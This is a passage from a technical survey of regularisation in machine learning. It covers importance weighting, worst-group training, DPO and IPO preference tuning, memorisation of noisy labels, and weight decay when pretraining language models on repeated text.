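In real networks, the effect can fade much sooner. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks labelled about as many test images "dog" as the unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 models with different weights agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. The 82% is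 slightly inflated because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote over nine runs. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

Weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, restored part of the effect of importance weights, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton see this as a practical problem because the influence of an importance weight then depends on the strength of the weight decay, and nobody has a rule for choosing the two together. The same dependence appears in the two-example problem, where an importance weight of 100 gives w₂/w₁ = 2.48 with a ridge penalty of 0.1, but 0.76 with a penalty of 10⁻⁶.

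Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained how the effect of importance weights fades. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explained more simply that a weight of 100 is equivalent to 100 copies of the example, and that extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

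Importance weights can still help if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) study a two-layer linear model trained with squared loss on data where some classes have R times as many examples as others. The model learns each distinction between classes in a time inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. This value is about √R times larger for distinctions among common classes, so with R = 10 the model takes about three times as long to tell rare classes apart as common ones. Importance weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make all these times equal, but they don't change the final fit.

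They saw the same order of learning in a small network trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With importance weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70.

### Worst-group training needs an imperfect fit

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested worst-group training on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. Waterbirds consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence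 contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

This table gives the test accuracy on the group where each model did worst:

| Task and objective | Standard training | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average loss | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group loss | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average loss | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
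| CelebA, worst-group loss | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, average loss | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, worst-group loss | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

With standard training, every model fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The worst-group objective then made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, even though both models had fitted every training image, so Sagawa and colleagues' description of the two objectives as performing similarly does not fit that dataset. The zero-loss argument applies to minimisers of the objective, and real training stops before reaching one.

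Strong weight decay used a coefficient 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, enough to prevent a perfect fit. In models trained on the average loss, this lowered the worst group's accuracy by 39 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. A model that can't fit every training example has to make some errors, and errors on a group of 56 images barely raise the average loss. Regularisation therefore forces a trade-off between groups, and the worst-group objective resolves it in favour of the small ones.

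The improvement came with a small loss of average accuracy. With the worst-group objective, early stopping lowered average accuracy from 97.4% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 94.7% to 91.8% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, early stopping improved the worst group's accuracy, but stronger weight decay did not.

### A problem where separating the data prevents robustness

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, for some problems, every learning method that separates the training data with a given margin has these failures, so they are not always due to the particular objective used.

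In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

yμ_c + θyμ_s + Gaussian noise.

The core direction μ_c predicts the label in the same way in every environment. The spurious direction μ_s is perpendicular to it, and its relation to the label depends on θ, which differs between environments, such as hospitals. The training set contains N₁ examples from an environment with θ = 1 and N₂ from another, with each example marked by environment. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1.

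Let c and s be the inner products of the classifier's weights with μ_c and μ_s. The average signed score in an environment is c + θs. If s is positive and at least as large as c, this average is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least 1/2.

The theorem measures margins relative to the typical length of an input. It allows any sample sizes above 65, any target error ε and any margin γ up to 1/(4√N), where N = N₁ + N₂. Provided that θ in the second environment is not too far below zero, some combination of signal strengths, noise level and dimension makes each of these statements true with probability at least 99%:

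- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error below ε.
- The average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- A classifier that any method learns from the data has a robust error of at least 1/2 if it separates them with margin γ.

The last statement is about what a method can learn. A robust classifier that separates the data exists, since μ_c is one when ε is small enough. But μ_c and μ_s point in random directions in a very high-dimensional space, and the data contain too little information to distinguish μ_c from the many other separating classifiers.

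A rough calculation shows how the spurious direction enters the weights. Suppose 800 examples have θ = 1 and 100 have θ = 0, and that μ_c has length 1 and μ_s has length 2. Any part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs is nearly useless, so we can write the weights as a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient. Ignoring the noise, an example with coefficient a adds a to c and 4aθ to s. If all the coefficients are 1, then c = 900 and s = 3,200. The average signed score is 4,100 at θ = 1 but −2,300 at θ = −1.

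To make c larger than s, each of the 800 examples would need a coefficient less than 1/24 as large as those of the other 100. But in high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so an example's score comes mostly from its own coefficient. Giving all 800 examples a sizeable margin therefore requires 800 sizeable coefficients, and these add up along the spurious direction. The theorem requires the squared length of μ_s, divided by that of μ_c, to be at least a constant times 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ), so a smaller γ requires a stronger spurious signal.

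The successful algorithm splits the data from each environment in half. It uses one half to train a classifier for each environment and the other half to choose the weights for combining the two classifiers, under the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. In the calculation above, only the classifier from the environment with θ = 1 contains the spurious direction, so the constraint sets its weight to zero. The algorithm chooses only two weights at this stage, so it can't satisfy the constraint by memorising examples.

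Besides being limited to a linear setting, the theorem requires a margin, γ. It does so because a classifier with special cases for the training inputs, like the look-up table described earlier, could fit every label without changing its other predictions. The margin can be tiny, but γ has to be fixed before the dimension and signal strengths, so in any one problem the theorem doesn't cover classifiers with a margin smaller than γ.

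The theorem's condition on the second environment also matters. With 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second and the largest allowed γ, it requires θ in the second environment to be above about −0.04. If that θ were −1, giving the 100 examples coefficients eight times as large as the others would cancel the spurious parts, and a classifier with these coefficients could still fit every label.

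In simulations with θ = 1 and θ = 0, five published methods for learning robust classifiers fitted all the training data once the dimension was high enough. Their robust accuracy then fell towards that of ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm did not fit all the data and stayed robust.

Wald and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on random features of the Waterbirds images, adding a fairness penalty meant to equalise the false negative rate (the share of positive examples that the classifier misses) between water and land backgrounds. The penalty reduced the gap on test images when there were fewer than about 1,000 features, but with more, the classifier fitted every training image and the penalty stopped working. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, whatever the number of features. This gain is modest, and because both stages used the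 same images, the experiment did not test the data splitting that the proof relies on.

### Losses that keep the effect of importance weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the shape of the loss rather than to exact fitting. For large scores m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by 100 is the same as lowering the score by about 4.6, which becomes negligible as the scores grow. If the loss falls like 1/m instead, multiplying it by 100 is the same as dividing the score by 100, which never becomes negligible.

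They prove that with a loss that falls like 1/m^α, gradient descent on separable data tends to the direction that minimises the sum of each example's importance weight divided by its score to the power α. For the two examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2) and α = 1, this gives

w₂/w₁ = (ω₂/(2ω₁))^(1/3),

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the importance weights. The table compares this with the other ways of training on the same data:

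| Training | w₂/w₁, equal importance | w₂/w₁, importance of 100 at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, no penalty, limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic loss, stopped at t = 10 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| Logistic loss, ridge penalty of 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.48 |
| Loss falling like 1/m, limit | 0.79 | 3.68 |

In the main theorem, the training data come from two clusters, one with τ times as many examples as the other, and the test data contain both equally. The textbook importance weight for the rare cluster is τ, but the theorem uses about τ³ because of the cube root. With this weight, the test error goes to zero in high dimensions if the clusters are far enough apart, whereas the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

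In networks that had fitted all their training images, the new loss with importance weights beat the weighted logistic loss by up to nine percentage points. Its lead over other specialised methods was less clear. On cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, one of these methods scored 58.6% with its published settings, but a wider search over settings raised its score by ten points, putting it about two points ahead of the new loss. Stopping training early also improved results with both losses.

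Another approach is to use class-dependent margins. Some methods require the score for a rare class to be higher by a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues point out that this acts like an importance weight, and its effect fades in the same way. For example, requiring an extra 4.6 changes the loss from e^(−m) to about 100e^(−m). Other methods multiply the required score. If the example at (0, 2) must score three times as high as the one at (1, 0), the weights tend to the direction (1, 1.5) instead of (1, 0.5). This effect lasts, but there is little guidance on which multiple to choose.

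With a loss that falls more slowly, or with multiplied margins, a model can fit every example and still favour some of them. Wald and colleagues' theorem still applies if the classifier separates the data with margin γ. Weight decay and early stopping can avoid this by leaving some examples unfitted, but they need tuning and an objective that protects the small groups. Training may also have to stop earlier than ordinary test error would suggest, as *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* reports for perturbed inputs.

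### The pull towards a reference model in preference tuning

A penalty can similarly lose its effect when developers tune a language model on human preferences. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response a person preferred. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these comparisons. They then tune the language model to maximise the reward minus β times the language model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

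Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains without a reward model. For each pair, let h be the log-ratio of the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the model being trained, minus the same log-ratio under the reference model. DPO minimises the logistic loss of βh. Only the factor β remains of the separate KL penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show how the penalty for moving away from the reference model can lose its effect. If people prefer one response with probability p, the optimal βh is log(p/(1 − p)). When p = 1 this is infinite, so the rejected response gets probability zero for every β. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same optimum by treating DPO as logistic classification.

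Observed preferences are often this certain even though true preferences rarely are. If p = 0.8, three people all prefer the same response about half the time. With one judgement per pair, every observed preference is 0 or 1, and a flexible enough model can fit them all. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but can't change where training ends up. For example, a loss of 0.01 requires h = 46 when β = 0.1 and h = 0.46 when β = 10, and in both cases h keeps growing if training continues.

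DPO's pull toward the reference model survives if the model can't fit all the comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wills and colleagues stress that DPO's score differences must add up to zero around any such cycle, so no model can match all three preferences. The loss is then lowest when all the differences are zero, which means the three responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

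Reinforcement learning from human feedback is less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which in practice is regularised and assigns finite rewards even when every observed preference is 0 or 1. Because the rewards are finite, the KL penalty can still offset them.

DPO's loss also depends only on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, so both probabilities can fall while the loss decreases. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A was preferred to B. With β = 1, a model that gives them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% has a loss of 0.154. A model that gives A 1%, B one in a million and C the remaining 99% has a loss of only 0.0001, although it almost never produces the preferred response. Fisch and colleagues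 prove that when each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, the models that minimise DPO's loss include some of this kind.

### Bounded targets and separate penalties

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss and gives h a finite target of 1/(2β) for each observed preference. The table shows the probability of the preferred response for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model:

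| Preference probability p | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

In small experiments with three possible responses, one of which won all its comparisons, the policy trained with DPO ended up giving that response a probability of 1 at every β tested. The policy trained with IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

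A bounded target stops the ratio from growing without limit, but it doesn't control responses that are missing from the data. If nobody has compared C with anything and β = 1, IPO only requires A to be 1.65 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 42%, 25% and 33% for A, B and C meet this requirement, and so do 0.6%, 0.4% and 99%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is not unique in such cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) says that KL regularisation fails in IPO as well as in DPO. Its method adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, which reduced the damage to skills learned before preference tuning, such as mathematics.

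Fisch and colleagues also add a term to the DPO loss, γ times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference, averaged over the reference model's responses. This term still differs between models that fit all the comparisons, because it includes responses outside the training pairs. In the example with A, B and C, it equals 0.24γ for the sensible model and 5.0γ for the degenerate one. With γ = 0.1, the sensible model has the lower total loss, 0.18 against 0.50.

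Other changes address only part of the problem. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyses a variant with an added term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. This keeps their probability from collapsing, but the probability of the rejected responses can still go to zero. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each pair. It reports that performance commonly rises and then falls as the model moves away from the reference, so a better β may help during a run of limited length. But as long as β is finite, a pair whose preference is certain still has an infinite target.

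Training a reward model and fitting βh to its reward differences with a squared loss also gives finite targets. Fisch and colleagues tested this, with and without the extra KL term, on a summarisation task where they varied how often the longer summary was preferred. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preferences were unbiased, and better when the preferences were biased by length.

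## What experiments on deep networks and language models show

Most of the theorems above cover linear models or small networks, so we need experiments to measure how much fitting noise harms large networks and how much weight decay helps. Image classifiers are a good test case because they usually train on the same images many times. Large language models often train on each text only once, which changes the effect a penalty can have.

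### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reproduced every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes, compared with 85.8% after training on the true labels.

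The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

The architecture, the number of weights and the optimiser were the same for true and random labels, so they can't by themselves explain why the network generalised only with the true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if these networks could represent only simple functions, training error on random labels would have been high. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, much as in the later experiments on tempered overfitting.

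### What removing the regularisers cost

Zhang and colleagues then trained on the true labels with and without the networks' usual regularisers. One of these was data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. The table gives test accuracy:

| Network and data | Augmentation and weight decay | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
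| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84% (with dropout) | 72.95% | 67.18% | 59.80% |

Removing all explicit regularisation lowered Inception's test accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 points on ImageNet. The remaining 59.8% on ImageNet is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

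That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that penalties are unimportant. On ImageNet without augmentation, weight decay alone raised test accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered training accuracy from 99.5% to 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues switched the usual regularisers on and off without tuning their strength, so the table may understate what a tuned penalty can do.

The runs with random labels test only whether a penalty prevents memorisation, since no method can predict random labels for new images. Weight decay at its usual strength mostly failed to prevent it. Inception still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% of them on ImageNet, but AlexNet could not fit them.

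Another experiment shows that comparing the norms of different models can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with kernel regression and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390. Adding a ridge penalty improved neither model. On CIFAR-10, however, a ridge penalty lowered the error from 17% to 15% for a model that used features from a random convolutional network.

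### When weight decay prevents an exact fit

Networks often learn the correct pattern before they fit the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studies fully connected networks trained with known label noise. With noise on 20% of the labels, the networks at epoch 5 predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. With 80% noise, they still predicted the correct label for 83% of the corrupted examples.

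Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation of the wrong labels began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen. None of these runs reached 99.9% training accuracy, so the decline in test accuracy did not require an exact fit. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same late decline for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whose training accuracy on the noisy labels approached 100%.

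Strong enough weight decay can stop this memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% label noise. As weight decay increased, its training accuracy on the wrongly labelled images fell close to zero. A penalty this strong can also keep a network from learning rare but correct examples, as it did for waterbirds photographed on land.

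The kind of penalty matters too. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a variant of weight decay that favours weight matrices of low effective rank. On MNIST with 60% label noise, the final network was 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test images than one trained with ordinary weight decay, and it had memorised fewer of the wrong labels. The comparison uses networks at the end of training, so it doesn't cover ordinary weight decay with early stopping.

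### When weight decay changes which fit training finds

Weight decay can also improve a network that still fits every label. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a ResNet18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images. They kept total training fixed, so the network made 500 passes over the smallest set and one pass over the largest. With many passes, the network reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered its test error.

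A smaller norm does not fully explain this gain. In another experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues kept weight decay fixed and varied the initial step size, then cut the step size to 0.001 in every run after 250 epochs. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalised objective, but those that started with large steps had lower test error.

The proposed explanation is based on the noise from computing each update on only a few examples. Without weight decay, the signed scores keep growing, so each example's gradient shrinks and the noise dies out. Weight decay limits the scores, so with large steps the noise keeps moving the weights.

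D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts like an extra penalty on how much the network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. In support, they find that test error depends largely on the product of step size and weight decay, ηλ. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, the best product was about 0.005, and different combinations with the same product performed similarly.

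The conjecture remains unproved, and one of its predictions held for averages of the weights during training but not for the final weights after a cut in step size. The abstract's conclusion that "weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer" is also too strong. The experiments show that networks with equal norms can generalise differently, but this doesn't mean that limiting the norm has no benefit. In the vision transformer trained with label noise, strong weight decay clearly kept the network from memorising wrong labels.

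### Effective step size and stability

Weight decay can change training even when there is nothing to memorise. Suppose normalisation layers make a network's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. A perpendicular update of length 0.1 turns weights of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees and weights of length 5 by about 1.1 degrees. Weight decay keeps the weights short, so each update changes the predictions more.

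D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on text that it saw about once. A weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. They then turned weight decay off and adjusted the step size throughout training so that its ratio to the weight norm matched that in the runs with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve, so in this experiment weight decay affected the training loss only by changing that ratio.

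The match required 32-bit arithmetic. With the less precise 16-bit format common for language models, the matched runs diverged partway through. In a separate experiment with longer texts, 16-bit training without weight decay diverged for all three random seeds at a step size of 0.001, while training with weight decay stayed stable.

*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of stability, based on the curvature of the loss. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges along any direction whose curvature is above 2/η. In networks, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, typically rises during training until it hovers near this limit. A weight decay of γ adds γ to every curvature, so we would expect the sharpness of the unpenalised loss to hover near 2/η − γ.

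In one experiment, a fully connected network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.02 and γ = 0.02. The predicted limit on sharpness was 99.98, but the sharpness settled at about 80. The loss still went up and down from step to step, even though the sharpness was well below the limit.

Saether and colleagues attribute the low sharpness to weight decay shrinking the whole weight vector. In this network, shrinking the weights also lowered the sharpness, and strong enough decay lowered it more than training raised it. In convolutional networks the effect was too weak to keep the sharpness from reaching the usual limit, and weight decay only slowed its rise and damped its oscillations.

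All these experiments used small networks and computed each update from the full training set. They are evidence about how training proceeds, but they give little reason to expect better predictions on new data.

### Why language models are a different case

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log(probability), using the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. When a model is trained on each text only once, every batch is new to it, so its training loss is close to its loss on held-out text. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between the two, even without weight decay.

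Such a model is also far from an exact fit. The same words can continue in many ways, so the next token is a very noisy label. A loss of 3.4, typical of the small models below, corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 3% for the correct token. Results about exact fits therefore have little relevance to training on fresh text, but they become relevant when a model trains on the same text repeatedly, because text is scarce or during fine-tuning.

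Repeating training data may become more common, because the supply of text is growing more slowly than the computation spent on training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% and training computation grows fourfold.

### Repeating a limited amount of text

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and let them repeat it as often as was useful. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the held-out loss while the training loss was still falling. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, step size and the number of passes together for each model:

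| Parameters | Best weight decay | Multiple of 0.1 | Step size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 32 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 32 | 0.001 | 8 |

The paper's headline claim that the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value therefore holds only for the two largest models. The search also tested values a factor of two apart, so the exact optimum could be well above or below 3.2. The best value was lower with more unique text.

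These values are less extreme than they look. Weight decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the step size and λ is the decay. For the largest model, with a step size of 0.001, this is about 10,000 steps at a decay of 0.1 and about 310 steps at a decay of 3.2. Eight passes over the data take only about 6,400 steps. The product ηλ also varies only between 0.0024 and 0.0048 across the four models, so part of the increase in λ makes up for smaller step sizes.

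With this tuning, larger models were always better, in line with the linear theory in which a tuned penalty removes double descent. Kim and colleagues fit the loss as 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The loss of very large models would then approach 3.43, but the evidence for this limit is weak because the curve has three free constants and was fitted to only four models.

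Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, measured a similar benefit. With 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters, tuning only the number of passes gave a loss of 3.88. Tuning weight decay and step size as well lowered it to 3.42, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 2.1% to 3.3%. Adding a loss on inputs with randomly hidden tokens improved this result by at most about 0.03. Strong weight decay also removed most of the advantage that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, had shown over ordinary ones. Earlier comparisons had used a decay of 0.1 for both, which was too weak for repeated text.

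### When strong decay helps and when it hurts

The best strength depends on how often the text repeats. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes. In their simplest formula, repetition adds

P · R · N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. In single-pass training, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

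They then let a more flexible version of the formula choose the model size and number of passes for each budget. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

| Unique tokens | Arithmetic operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
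| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

Strong weight decay matters most when a lot of computation is used on little text. But Lovelace and colleagues used the same step sizes for both strengths. Since weight decay changes the effective step size, some of the differences, including the single-pass disadvantage, may come from step sizes that suited one strength better than the other. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tuned the step size and also found that more repetition called for more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.

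Other training choices, such as batch size, can partly replace explicit regularisation. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion unique tokens. Computing each update from 64 sequences of text instead of 512 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. With 64 sequences, a weight decay of 0.3 worked best from the first pass until the loss stopped improving. Tuning weight decay mattered more with large batches and scarcer data.

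This looks inconsistent with the result from Kim and colleagues, whose 300-million-parameter model needed a decay of 1.6 with the same ratio of parameters to tokens and the same batch size. They repeated the text in a fixed order, while Min reshuffled it on every pass. In Min's comparison, a fixed order raised the loss from 2.977 to 3.011. The step-size schedules also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in decay reshuffling explains.

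Min suggests that small batches help because their noisier updates act as a regulariser, which is similar to D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation. But training with batches of 16 sequences led to more overfitting than training with batches of 64, so extra noise does not always help.

The best penalty also depends on whether we use one model or average several. Kim and colleagues found that averaging three separately trained 300-million-parameter models beat their predicted limit of 3.43 for a single model. Large ensembles usually did best when each member was trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which made each one overfit more. As with random forests, averaging removes much of the variance, so the penalty needs to remove less.

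Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, so it also risks memorisation. *Spectral Weight Decay* reports experiments on BERT-base, an older language model, fine-tuned with noisy labels. On every dataset and at every noise level, a penalty favouring low-rank changes to the original weights gave higher accuracy than a penalty on the squared distance from them, by up to 4.6 points. BERT is much smaller than current language models and does not generate text, so the result may not carry over to them.

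### Testing a particular network

The best weight decay varies so much that it is safer to measure its effect than to copy a published value. A useful test adds label noise on purpose:

1. Set aside two held-out sets, one for choosing settings and one for the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues point out that picking the best stopping time on a test set makes its accuracy look too good.
2. Change a known share of the training labels, such as 10% or 20%, to wrong classes, and keep a record of which ones.
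3. Train with several strengths of weight decay, including zero, and several training lengths for each. Tune the step size for every combination.
4. For each run, record the held-out error, the calibration and the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces.
5. Repeat the best runs with different random seeds. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the loss of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 0.008.

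Each training length needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, because the loss halfway through a long run would make strong weight decay look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues found that models with strong weight decay had a higher loss than the others for much of the run but overtook them near the end.

The results can suggest what weight decay is doing:

| Compared with no weight decay | Likely effect |
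|---|---|
| The network reproduces fewer wrong labels, and held-out error falls | It prevents an exact fit |
| The network still reproduces every wrong label, but held-out error falls | It leads training to a different exact fit |
| A run without decay, with the step size adjusted to match, gives the same loss curve | It changes the effective step size |

Suppose two classes are otherwise easy to separate, data is plentiful, and a share p of the labels is flipped at random. The nearest-neighbour rule then has an error of about p on clean labels, which is a useful reference point. If a network reproduces every flipped label but has a much lower error on clean labels, it has fitted the noise without carrying most of it over to its predictions on new inputs. Random flips are easier to study than real mistakes, which often cluster among similar examples, so the settings that work best with random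 flips may not be the best ones for the original data.

If training stops before an exact fit, the gradient-matching method of Rudoler and colleagues is another way to check a proposed penalty. It measures the share of the squared loss gradient that the penalty explains, from 0 (no better than having no penalty) to 1 (a perfect match). A high share doesn't prove that the penalty would produce the same network, so they recommend retraining with it and comparing the results.

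Calibration should be measured separately from error, because a model with low error can still give poor probabilities. The held-out labels should contain the same noise as the training labels. If 20% of the training labels in a two-class problem are flipped, an ideal model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8. Measured against clean labels, that model would look underconfident because its predictions would be right more than 80% of the time. If rescaling the scores corrects the probabilities, the weight decay and stopping time don't need to change for calibration alone.
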